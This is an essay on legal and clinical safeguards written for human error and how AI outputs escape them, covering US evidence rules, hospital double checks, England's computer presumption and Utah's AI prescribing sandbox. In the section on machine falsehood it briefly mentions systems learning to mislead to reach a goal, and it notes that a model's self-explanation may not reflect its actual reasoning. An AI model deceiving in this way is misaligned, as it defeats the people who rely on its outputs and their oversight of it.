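# Safeguards designed for human error: where AI outputs escape them and how to rewrite them

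## How safeguards against human error work, and three ways AI outputs escape them

A safeguard is a procedure that a rule requires in order to prevent, expose or correct error. Courts, hospitals, audit firms and employers all depend on safeguards. Witnesses swear oaths and face cross-examination, physicians hold licences, and a second nurse checks a dangerous dose before the first one gives it. Most safeguards developed in response to the mistakes people commonly make, and Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that artificial intelligence (AI) errs differently enough to need new ones. AI systems now do some of the work that existing safeguards cover, but sometimes the safeguard does not apply to what the system produces, and sometimes it applies but checks nothing that matters.

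US evidence law has safeguards against unreliable expert opinion that may not cover AI outputs. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling a human expert must show the judge that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Opposing counsel can then question the expert about those methods in front of the jury. But if a technician types a question into a program and brings the printed answer to court, with no idea how the program works, the technician can answer questions only about the typing and the printing. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, describes a witness who presents a facial recognition match after having merely "pressed the button", and finds Rule 702 "not clearly applicable" to that testimony. The rule against hearsay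 probably doesn't help either, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reprints the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who thinks American evidence rules mostly cope with AI. An expert who relies on an AI tool already has to show that the tool is reliable, but the rules leave a gap for witnesses who are not experts. In Bellin's example, no rule squarely forbids a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. A proposed Rule 707 would close the gap, but the committee held it back for further study in May 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

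ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write documents. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task in several steps, operating other software as it goes. The outputs that matter for safeguards are scores (the strength of a face match), drafted documents (a discharge summary), recommendations (a dose) and actions that an agent takes (a payment). A person can read a draft before signing it, but an agent may have made a payment before anyone checks it. Legal definitions do not always cover all these outputs. The redrafted Rule 707 takes its definition from a 2020 statute on systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which describes a drafted summary only loosely.

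### The parts of a safeguard

To see why the technician's printout slips past Rule 702, it helps to take a safeguard apart. It has four pieces:

- a trigger, the condition in the rule that decides whether the safeguard applies at all;
- a function, which is what the safeguard does for those who rely on it;
- an assumed human failure, the kind of mistake its designers expected;
- a consequence for breach, meaning what happens when someone skips it.

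Rule 702 applies when an expert witness gives opinion testimony. It guards against experts who are surer than their methods allow by exposing a weak basis for an opinion before a jury relies on it. If the party calling the expert cannot show that the opinion has a sound basis, the judge keeps it out. A jury looking at the technician's printout needs this protection just as much, but the rule does not apply because no expert is giving an opinion.

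Written rules tend to state what triggers them and leave some of the rest unsaid. That is tolerable as long as everyone involved is a person, because people fill in what is missing from experience.

### The second nurse

Many hospitals require two people to check certain "high-alert" medications, such as insulin, heparin, opioids and chemotherapy, before a patient gets them. Mistakes with these drugs do more harm than mistakes with others, though they are not necessarily more common. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering.

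Vermont Psychiatric Care Hospital's *High Alert Policy* (2014) requires two registered nurses to verify every dose of subcutaneous insulin before a patient receives it, and both must cosign the order in the electronic record. The policy contains little else about the check. Shared Health's *Safety Controls for High-Alert Medications* (2023), a provincial standard from Manitoba, is eight pages long and much more exacting.

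Vermont requires the check for any dose of subcutaneous insulin. Manitoba requires it when someone calculates, prepares or gives a dose of a drug on a high-alert list, or changes the rate at which the drug is infused. Emergencies are exempt and follow their own procedures. Staff who prepare a drug from a standard recipe need no second calculation, and nurses in adult intensive care may adjust a few infusions, including propofol, on a prescriber's order without the check. A practitioner working alone does both checks, if possible with an unrelated task in between. Otherwise both checkers must be licensed, and student nurses may not do either check.

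The patient usually can't work out whether the dose is right, so the second nurse's job is to reach a separate answer before the patient receives the drug. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), calls for each person to check without knowing the other's result. Holding up a syringe and saying "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" defeats the purpose, because the question contains the answer. According to ISMP, many staff see the check mainly as a way to share responsibility. A second signature does that even when nobody has recalculated anything, so the check can fail to provide a second answer without anyone noticing.

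The check assumes that the error is a slip inside one person's head, such as a miscalculated dose. ISMP calls this an endogenous error, and a second person will rarely make exactly the same one. Checking separately also guards against confirmation bias, since people who inspect a syringe they prepared themselves tend to see what they expect to see. It does much less against what ISMP calls exogenous errors, which come from the surroundings, because the second nurse sees the same confusing label or badly designed package. The check also assumes that the second person knows enough to notice a mistake. ISMP Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Independent Double Checks* (2016) acknowledges that its earlier bulletin never stated qualifications for the second checker; it was "assumed and preferred" that this would be a regulated professional who understood the order.

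Both policies are vaguest about what happens after a breach. They require the check before the dose, so a nurse who cannot get one should not go ahead, but neither sets a penalty. Shared Health requires audits at least once a year and otherwise relies on professional self-regulation and individual accountability. That makes sense for people who have a licence and a job to lose, but not for software, which has neither.

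### Three ways out

ADCES, the US association of diabetes care and education specialists, describes hospital software called EndoTool that calculates insulin doses. It builds a mathematical model of the patient from 11 factors in its intravenous version and 13 in its subcutaneous version, including kidney function and steroids. It updates the model as glucose readings come in and recommends a dose, which the bedside nurse confirms.

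A coverage gap is a case in which an AI output does a regulated job but does not meet the rule's trigger. For example, a ward's policy might require a second nurse to recalculate an insulin dose whenever a nurse calculates one. If a program calculates the dose instead, nobody has a duty to recalculate it. Vermont's wording avoids this gap because it applies to the dose. Manitoba's standard is less clear. It covers "all calculations", but it defines the check as the work of a second practitioner acting separately "from the first practitioner", and when software does the calculation there may be no first practitioner. A sensible manager would probably apply the standard to software anyway, but it would be better not to depend on that. The same question arises at the University of Toledo, where a draft hospital policy has two registered nurses check dose calculations for chemotherapy but, for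 intravenous insulin, refers to approved order sets with electronic calculation of doses and rate changes. The insulin may still be checked, but someone there has to decide whether an electronic calculation needs a second look.

Safeguards can also fail to cover AI when it does the checking. *A new set of eyes* presents a head-mounted camera for anaesthesia staff that reads the labels on syringes and vials and can warn the wearer when they do not match, which is a large part of the second checker's job. Manitoba's conditions on who may check all concern people, so they don't cover how accurately the camera reads labels, and on a literal reading its check doesn't count. A hospital could therefore have an accurate camera whose checks don't count under its rule, or an inaccurate one that nobody has tested.

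Nominal review is human sign-off that satisfies the rule although the person did not, or could not, check the output. With the insulin program, for example, two nurses might each compare the syringe with the number on the screen and then cosign. On any ordinary interpretation, they have complied with Vermont's policy. They have verified that the syringe matches the recommendation, but neither has tested the recommendation itself. They could not easily do so at the bedside, because the model uses a dozen or so inputs and shifts as new readings arrive. An experienced nurse may still balk at a dose that looks wildly wrong for the patient, which is useful but is not the check the policy describes.

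This problem is much older than AI. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children in a hospital whose policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of them. Nurses checked independently in 1% of administrations, and in 93% of checks they shared information as they went. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or milder errors. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop mandating it, while ISMP still recommends it for a few carefully chosen tasks. I doubt the observations settle that dispute, because they include so few independent checks that they can hardly show whether independence works. Westbrook also describes a later simulation in which enforced independence helped experienced nurses but not those with under five years in the job.

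There is little disagreement on the narrower point that a signature is weak evidence of a check. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) review 14 studies and warn that a documented second check may not have been independent or attentive. The obstacles they list are interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available second nurse. A program that is nearly always right would probably give a busy nurse another reason to sign without checking carefully.

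A mismatched check covers the AI output, and people may carry it out faithfully, but it tests for a human error the system doesn't make or misses one it does make. Suppose both nurses diligently redo the multiplication of body weight by dose per kilogram. The program doesn't make multiplication errors, so the check passes every time. The program may still go wrong elsewhere, for example in choosing a dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports both inaccuracy and inconsistency in language models' dosing recommendations for patients with kidney impairment. A double check can't easily catch inconsistency, because the nurses see only one of the answers the same question might have produced. The mismatch is worst where the check has been reduced to arithmetic. ISMP's full checklist also covers whether the dose suits the patient's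 age, weight and laboratory values, so a nurse who worked through it would have a real chance of catching the kidney error.

The problem is worse if both nurses ask the same language model for help. They may work in separate rooms and never speak, as the rule requires, and still arrive at the same wrong dose. The error is then one of ISMP's traps, because it is part of the surroundings in which both nurses work. Nurses see part of this danger. In the 17 interviews behind *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, most worried first that a model would "sound convincing while actually being wrong", and those in newborn intensive care specifically mentioned doses and decimal points.

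An output that escapes a safeguard is untested, but it may well be better than what it replaced. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a trial on 91 prescribing-error scenarios in which a pharmacist working with a language model was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone at detecting errors that could cause serious harm. But the pair's overall accuracy was only 61%, so a hospital that wanted to count the model as a checker would need to know which errors make up the other 39%.

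### Rules about actors and rules about functions

The imaginary ward policy and the Vermont policy differ by a few words. The phrase "when a nurse calculates" makes the ward policy actor-based, meaning that it applies because of who or what acts. Other actor-based rules may apply to a witness, a physician or an employee. The phrase "any dose of subcutaneous insulin" makes the Vermont policy function-based. Function-based rules apply because of the task or how someone uses the output, regardless of who or what produced it. Real rules often mix the two types. Vermont's policy has a function-based trigger, but it allows only registered nurses to do the verifying.

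For over a decade, hospitals have had a rule that allows a machine to help with a safety check. The Joint Commission (2015), which accredits American hospitals, required staff to match the blood to the order and the patient to the blood before a transfusion. Two people could do this, or one person using automated identification such as bar coding. The rule states the task first, then the permitted ways to do it. A bar-code reader is an easier case than a language model because it does one narrow job.

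Naming an actor in a rule is useful because a word like "nurse" implies training, an examination, a regulator and someone accountable for mistakes, so the drafter need not list them. A drafter who removes the word has to work out which of these the rule relied on and restore them in another form. A better trigger also closes only the coverage gap. Vermont's wording covered the program's dose, but the two nurses could still only compare a syringe with a screen.

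This suggests an order of work for anyone writing or judging such a rule. The first step is to find the gap by comparing what triggers the rule with what the AI system produces in the court, clinic, audit or workplace concerned. The second is to compare how the system fails with how people fail at the same task, since a check aimed at the wrong failure can seem to work for years. Because adding a human reviewer is the obvious repair, the third step is to test whether reviewers catch the errors before relying on them. It then makes sense to draft the rule around its function, and finally to set the checks, including how many cases to sample, based on the expected failures.

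## Finding the gap in court: rules made for human witnesses

Trials depend on people telling a jury about things the jury did not see. A witness can mislead the jury by lying, misremembering, having misperceived the event or describing it ambiguously. An expert witness may also have reached an opinion by a poor method. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that machines can also mislead a jury, but in different ways that safeguards designed for people often fail to expose.

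### The safeguards one by one

Ordinary witnesses may testify only about matters they know first-hand, which keeps out gossip and guesswork. The technician who printed a face match can testify that the program produced that result, but nobody in the courtroom knows first-hand that the faces match.

The oath is meant to deter lying by reminding witnesses of their duty and exposing them to prosecution for perjury, but neither works on a program. People can still build a program to mislead, as Volkswagen's engineers did with software that reported false emissions during pollution tests. The oath would bind those engineers only if somebody called them as witnesses.

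Cross-examination tests more, because a lawyer can probe a witness's memory, eyesight, motives and choice of words. Roth imagines an eyewitness who is "damn sure" about a suspect and means roughly 80% sure, while the jury assumes 99%. A lawyer could clear that up with one question. If a program reports that a disease was "most likely" the cause of death, the wording is just as ambiguous, but there is no witness to question. Roth foresaw courts questioning systems that could answer, and a language model can do so. But its explanation of an earlier output is more generated text, and it may not describe how the model arrived at that output.

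The hearsay rule supports cross-examination by excluding most statements made outside court when a party offers them as true, since the other side cannot question whoever made them. Under the Federal Rules, only a person can make a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant, charged with re-entering the United States after deportation, said that the arrest had happened in Mexico. An officer had typed coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a labelled digital tack north of the border. The federal appeals court accepted that a tack placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay", but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because the program had placed it. The court left concerns about accuracy to other rules. That is probably harmless for Google Earth, but the same reasoning would also exempt a face match made by software from the hearsay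 rule.

The remaining rules, those on experts, target weak methods, so they come closest to the safeguard required for AI outputs. Rule 702 may not cover the technician with the printout, and Roth doubts that such rules are always enough even when an expert testifies. Some experts do little more than read out a machine's results, so the jury hears a lawyer question the expert, but no one examines the machine that produced the opinion.

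### Authentic but untested

A party with no expert still has to authenticate the output, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. The judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the printout came from the system in question. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify an electronic record in writing, so nobody has to come to court to authenticate it.

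If the police offer a face match with such a certificate, the certificate can establish that the software ran on a certain day and reported a score of 92. The jury still doesn't know how often a match with that score is wrong, or how well the software handles dark, grainy pictures. Furman points out that, according to the official note to Rule 902(13), the other side may still object that the information is unreliable. But it needs grounds for the objection, and it may have no access to the software.

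Roth reads the words "accurate result" as one permitted way of authenticating a record, drafted in 1968 with computerised business records in mind, and not as a general requirement of accuracy, although they look like a test of reliability. Some judges have asked for more. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines 19 federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026. In one, the court declined to give blanket approval to the government's spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the certificate did nothing to establish where they came from or whether they were reliable. In another, the court found that certificates for data on a delivery truck's movements did not address the accuracy of the system.

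So courts sometimes catch an unreliable machine under Rule 901(b)(9), but it would be unwise to count on the rule. The party offering the evidence relied on it in only two of the 19 cases. In ten of the other 17, courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible without it. The usual alternative was a witness who knew what the item was, and such a witness need not show that the system is accurate. Most of the disputes concerned data from phones, computers and tracking devices, so they reveal little about how courts would treat a program's opinion.

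### How a machine's statement can be false

Roth groups the ways a machine can mislead into three "black box dangers": falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error. They can come from the people who design the machine, give it inputs or operate it, or from the machine itself.

Falsehood by design includes the Volkswagen software, but it does not require a dishonest programmer. A system may learn to mislead because doing so helps it reach a goal. Roth cites an experiment in which robots competing for food learned to suppress information that would have led others to it.

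An inarticulate machine gives an output that is correct in some sense but misleads people. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct correctly measures the air around it, but a jury that takes the reading for the room's temperature will be wrong. Testing the thermometer for faults would not reveal the problem, because the thermometer works.

Analytical errors are more varied, and some are programming mistakes. An expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine used in New Jersey, documented 19,500 errors and thought that nine could affect a reading. A court declined to exclude the results, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had produced a false reading. The state's supreme court did require changes for the future. Other errors come from judgement calls, such as how much of a faint DNA signal to dismiss as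 noise. A system that learns from examples can also pick up a false pattern. Roth imagines one that is trained on 300 street encounters classified by police and infers that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal.

DNA software shows how hard such errors are to find. When a sample mixes several people's DNA, programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same evidence if the suspect did not

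A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if not. Judges generally admit these programs once validation studies show a low error rate. Roth objects to relying on these studies alone, because they often use cleaner samples than real casework, while laboratories turn to the software for the mixtures that human analysts find too difficult. Roth also argues that the studies can show how often a program wrongly includes someone but can't easily show whether a ratio of 1,000 should have been 10. A laboratory can test a blood-alcohol machine on a sample of known strength, but it can't test these programs against a known likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on the model's assumptions.

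In a New York murder case, *People v. Hillary*, the two programs disagreed about whether the defendant was a likely contributor to a DNA mixture. Courts in many places had accepted both programs as reliable, so the usual test of admissibility could not help a jury choose between them.

Roth does not want to exclude machine evidence wholesale, since a ban on complex or secret software would catch Google Earth as well. The article instead collects checks for each stage of a case:

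- Before anyone uses the machine, rules can govern its design, testing and operation. California, for example, makes technicians watch a driver for 15 minutes before a breath test, in case the driver belches or vomits and spoils the reading.
- Before trial, the defence can get the machine's earlier outputs, its source code where necessary, and time to run it with different assumptions.
- When deciding whether to admit the output, the judge can test the software as well as the theory behind it, and hear from software engineers.
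- During the trial, the opponent can show that the machine has contradicted itself or that its designer had a reason to favour one side. Where the inputs matter, whoever entered them can testify.
- Before the verdict, the judge can warn the jury about particular errors, or require corroboration, perhaps from a second program.

Running the program with different assumptions is probably the nearest substitute for cross-examination, because it resembles putting hypothetical questions to an expert. Source code is harder to use, since TrueAllele has 170,000 lines of it and few defendants can pay someone to read them. Requiring a second program would have ended the *Hillary* case before trial, but a second program is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Two programs built on the same flawed data could agree and both be wrong.

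These are proposals, and some would suit people too. Roth later argued in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that evidence law gives litigants too little chance to challenge any source whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, including animals and people whose statements are used in court although they do not testify.

### Whom can a defendant confront?

The Sixth Amendment also gives criminal defendants in the United States the right to be "confronted with the witnesses against" them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this right to "testimonial" hearsay, roughly, formal statements made to establish a fact for a prosecution. The prosecution generally has to produce the person who made the statement, unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) extended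 this to forensic analysts' certificates. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Court held that a laboratory could not send a colleague to testify in place of the analyst who had certified a blood-alcohol report.

Those cases all involved an absent person. Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Bullcoming* left open how to treat raw data from a machine, and lower courts have mostly ruled against defendants. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a defendant argued that data from a gas chromatograph used to test a blood sample for alcohol and the drug PCP were the technicians' statements. The appeals court disagreed because the technicians could only have repeated what the machine printed. California's supreme court decided in *People v. Lopez* (2012) that machines cannot be witnesses. Justice Liu dissented, fearing that courts might "gradually recreate through machines instead of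 magistrates" the old practice of taking evidence in private.

Under these rulings, the prosecution has to bring an analyst to court if the analyst writes the incriminating conclusion. If the laboratory automates that step, there may be nobody to bring, so the defendant can lose this safeguard. Roth objects that this rewards the state for making the human part of the work less visible. The Amendment was originally aimed partly at sworn statements that magistrates took in private and the Crown then used at trial. Roth thinks secret software built for prosecutions raises a similar problem, because the people responsible for the accusation don't have to answer for it in court. Defendants could still challenge the machine in other ways, such as sending its makers written questions or having their own expert present when it runs.

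Precedent is against this. *Crawford* defined testimony as a "solemn declaration", a description that hardly fits a printout, and Roth concedes that most scholars who have considered the question think only the people behind a machine can be witnesses. Some judges also consider it impractical to confront a machine. Welton (2024), in the Stanford Law Review, replies that practicality depends on the machine, and works out which rights would be most meaningful given a machine's characteristics.

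A more recent ruling, *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), tightened the rules for human analysts by barring an expert from telling the jury what an absent analyst found as the basis for the expert's own opinion. According to Furman, most lower courts seem to go further and forbid the expert to rely on the absent analyst's report at all. But if software produced the finding, there may be no absent analyst, and the ruling may not help the defendant.

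### Two cases in which an expert took the stand

In *State v. Puloka*, a triple-murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to use AI-enhanced video as evidence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurred footage of the shooting on a phone, and a defence expert sharpened it with Topaz Video AI, which uses machine learning to increase a video's resolution. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the prosecution's analyst testified that the new version had 16 times as many pixels as the original, contained information not in the original, and altered shapes and colours. The jury might have mistaken a detail added by the program for something the camera had recorded.

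The judge excluded the enhanced video in March 2024, but the jury could still see the original footage. Washington follows the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field, and the judge decided that the relevant field was forensic video analysis. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* (2026) describes the defence expert as a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training, who admitted under cross-examination to not knowing what videos the tool had learned from.

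*Matter of Weber*, a New York case from October 2024, concerned a family trust that kept a property in the Bahamas. The beneficiary's expert calculated what the trust would have earned by selling it in 2004 and investing the money, and cross-checked the figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. According to the opinion on the New York Courts website, the expert could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, say what sources it used or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 in a certain index fund would have grown to by January 2021. It gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000 on three court computers.

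The differences are tiny, about 0.3%, but a calculation with fixed inputs should have a single answer. Repeating the question was a good test because it revealed an inconsistency that questioning the expert could not have. The judge also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Those questions were less useful, since a chatbot's description of its own reliability is not a measurement of it. The judge concluded that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing.

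None of this decided the case, as the judge had already found that the trustee did nothing wrong and that the expert's work was unreliable for ordinary reasons. The calculations covered a period starting more than three years before the trust owned the property, and left out taxes and fees. Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, sees no need for a special duty to disclose AI. An expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so the other side can check the assumptions, and the same principle covers a chatbot. On this view, reminding experts to "show their work" would have been enough.

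Many lawyers would say the same of AI evidence generally. The Justice Speakers Institute argues that anything a party uses to prove a fact is evidence, whatever technology produced it, and that the existing tests already govern it. A few commenters on proposed Rule 707 told the federal committee that there was no problem to fix yet. *People v. Wakefield* (2022) is a good example for their side. New York's highest court accepted DNA software in that case after a full *Frye* hearing, where experts explained the mathematics and pointed to peer-reviewed studies.

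But *Puloka*, *Weber* and *Wakefield* all had an expert to question. They show that the old rules work well once something triggers them, but offer little guidance on a technician with a printout or a record with a certificate. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some uses never come before a jury. The Institute's examples include risk scores that inform detention decisions, yet the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply at bail hearings. Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, worries most about AI that police use to generate leads and never disclose. Flexible rules do little to help defendants who don't know there was any AI use to challenge.

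### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the current position to an Act of 1999. Until that Act took effect, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. The repeal of section 69 left the courts with an older presumption about mechanical devices.

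The presumption contributed to the Post Office prosecutions, in which courts wrongly convicted hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran its branches. Faults in Horizon, the branches' accounting software, had produced shortfalls that did not exist, but the presumption spared prosecutors from having to prove that the software worked. A sub-postmaster could rebut it by showing that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and its supplier had most of the relevant records. The presumption was not the only cause of the convictions, because the Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about the faults.

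Another English rule does test machine evidence. When a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires proof that the information was accurate. That rule would have caught a clerk's typing error, but not errors that arose inside Horizon.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, was among those who responded before the April deadline. In September 2026 the government still listed the exercise as a closed call for evidence, and it does not appear to have published a response.

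Going back to the old rule would not be enough for AI. Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, told the ministry that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated because many newer systems work with probabilities. A facial recognition program can work as designed and still pick the wrong person, since some of its likely matches will be false. Requiring proof that the computer was working properly might have helped the sub-postmasters, but it would be the wrong check for a face match. The court would do better to ask how often similar matches are wrong.

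### Reports that a model drafts and an officer signs

Probable Futures also lists witness statements and crime reports among the documents that generative AI now produces for the criminal justice system. In the United States, products such as Axon's Draft One turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. The officer was at the scene, can take an oath and can face cross-examination, so all the safeguards for human witnesses apply, whether the officer or the software chose the words.

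That matters because a police report often stands in for memory. Suppose the draft attributes a threat to the wrong person, and a tired officer signs it. Months later the officer rereads the report before testifying and repeats the mistake in good faith. A defence lawyer who compares the testimony with the report will find that they agree. If the officer has forgotten the incident by then, Rule 803(5) may allow the report to be read to the jury, provided that the officer "made or adopted" it while the events were fresh. An officer who signed a model's draft has arguably adopted it, no matter how carefully the officer read it.

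California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose on a report when AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Police must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, and record which footage the draft came from.

The signature probably adds the least, since officers sign their reports anyway and people tend to accept what a machine has written. The first draft is more promising because a lawyer can compare it with the recording and the signed report. If an obvious error in the draft remains in the signed report, that is good evidence that the officer did not check it. But most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so someone has to make that comparison well before any trial.

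## Finding the gap in the clinic: neither a licensed practitioner nor an ordinary device

In the United States, states license the people who diagnose and prescribe, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the devices those people use. A program that questions a patient and then renews a prescription does a practitioner's job, but it is a product, so state and federal regulators can each easily treat it as the other's responsibility. A company has run such a program in Utah since January 2026, under an agreement that specifies which rules the state has waived.

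### Licences for people, clearance for devices

Before practising alone, a physician earns an accredited degree, passes national examinations and treats patients under supervision. The state then mostly trusts the physician's judgement across all of medicine, although each hospital decides which procedures a physician may perform there. A state board can investigate complaints and fine physicians, suspend them or revoke their licences. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, traces this system to the late nineteenth century, when patients had to choose among unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. The Flexner Report of 1910 showed how much medical schools varied, and the reforms that followed standardised training.

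The FDA's review is much narrower. A manufacturer states what a device is for, and the agency looks at the evidence for that use. This approach suits a program that reads CT scans, because a reviewer can measure how well it performs a limited set of tasks. Bressman, who teaches medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks it is a poor fit for generative AI, since one model can interpret a laboratory result, suggest a dose and advise on living with diabetes. It may also be unclear which company should answer to the regulator. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the same university, points out that one firm may build the underlying model, another adapt it for medicine and others add plug-ins.

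The FDA can clear software that uses a language model if its task is narrow enough. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes software from the company UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025 for managing medication in type 2 diabetes. Patients talk or type to an AI agent, and the software applies a treatment plan that their own clinician has specified. UpDoc calls it the first cleared device in which patients interact directly with a large language model. Yet an FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Perhaps the agency doesn't count UpDoc's agent as a chatbot. The clearance is much narrower than a general licence to practise, since it covers only one disease and the software follows a plan written by a human.

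### The exclusion for advice that a professional can check

Congress took some medical software out of the FDA's hands in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Under that law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) both discuss:

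- The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives or supports recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

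The last condition explains why Congress could reasonably make the exclusion. If a licensed professional can check the reasoning, the licensing system protects the patient and a second regulator adds little. A program that recommends a blood-pressure drug and displays the guideline and the patient's readings easily meets the condition. Even if a language model's stated reasons do not show how it reached the recommendation, a physician can judge whether those reasons are medically sound, which may be enough for a simple choice.

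However, the condition concerns the software's intended purpose, not how professionals use it. A developer can meet the condition by displaying the basis for every recommendation, even if busy physicians never read that information. The exclusion therefore relies on a check that the law does not require anyone to perform.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its reading of the exclusion. According to the health care law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency had previously expected excluded software to offer a list of options. It now intends not to regulate software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency does not define that phrase. Critics of the old approach, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, complained that it made developers invent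 choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. They were right that adding poor options to a list protects nobody, but a list does require the physician to choose, whereas a single recommendation can be accepted with a click.

The exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals, so it does not apply to a program that deals with patients directly. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. Bressman reads the agency's guidance to mean that a system that renews prescriptions by itself is a device. The executives of Doctronic, the company in the Utah case, consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. If they are right, the system is outside the FDA's authority but needs a licence, and Utah has no licence for software.

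### What Utah waived for Doctronic

Doctronic runs a free chatbot that answers health questions and sells video visits with physicians for $39. Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which a state office can relax particular rules for one company for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, the office, the company and the state's licensing division had all signed the agreement by 24 October 2025. It lets Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a fixed list of about 190. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

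A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Next it asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy; otherwise a physician takes over. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

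To make this lawful, the state had to relax several rules that apply to people. The agreement replaced some of their functions and dropped others:

| Rule that Utah relaxed | What the rule does for patients | What replaced it | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may practise without a licence, and a telehealth provider's licence must be active and in good standing | Keeps out people who have not shown competence and removes those who prove unsafe | The drug list, physician review at the start, monthly reports and the state's power to end the agreement at any time | A standard test of competence before the start |
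| A telehealth provider must take and document a clinical history, with limits on relying on a history that the patient supplies | Reveals reasons not to prescribe | The set workflow of checks and questions | A clinician's sense of whether the answers are complete or believable |
| A telehealth provider must be able to refer patients to suitable services near them | Gets a patient to the right care quickly | Referral to a Doctronic physician | Knowledge of services near the patient |
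| A telehealth provider must keep medical records and give patients access to them | Lets the patient and the next clinician see what happened | A log of each decision, open to review | The patient's access to the record under this rule |
| A prescriber answers to the state for unlawful or unprofessional conduct | Gives the person who signs a reason to check | Patients' right to sue, which the agreement preserves | Professional discipline for a physician who only lends a name |

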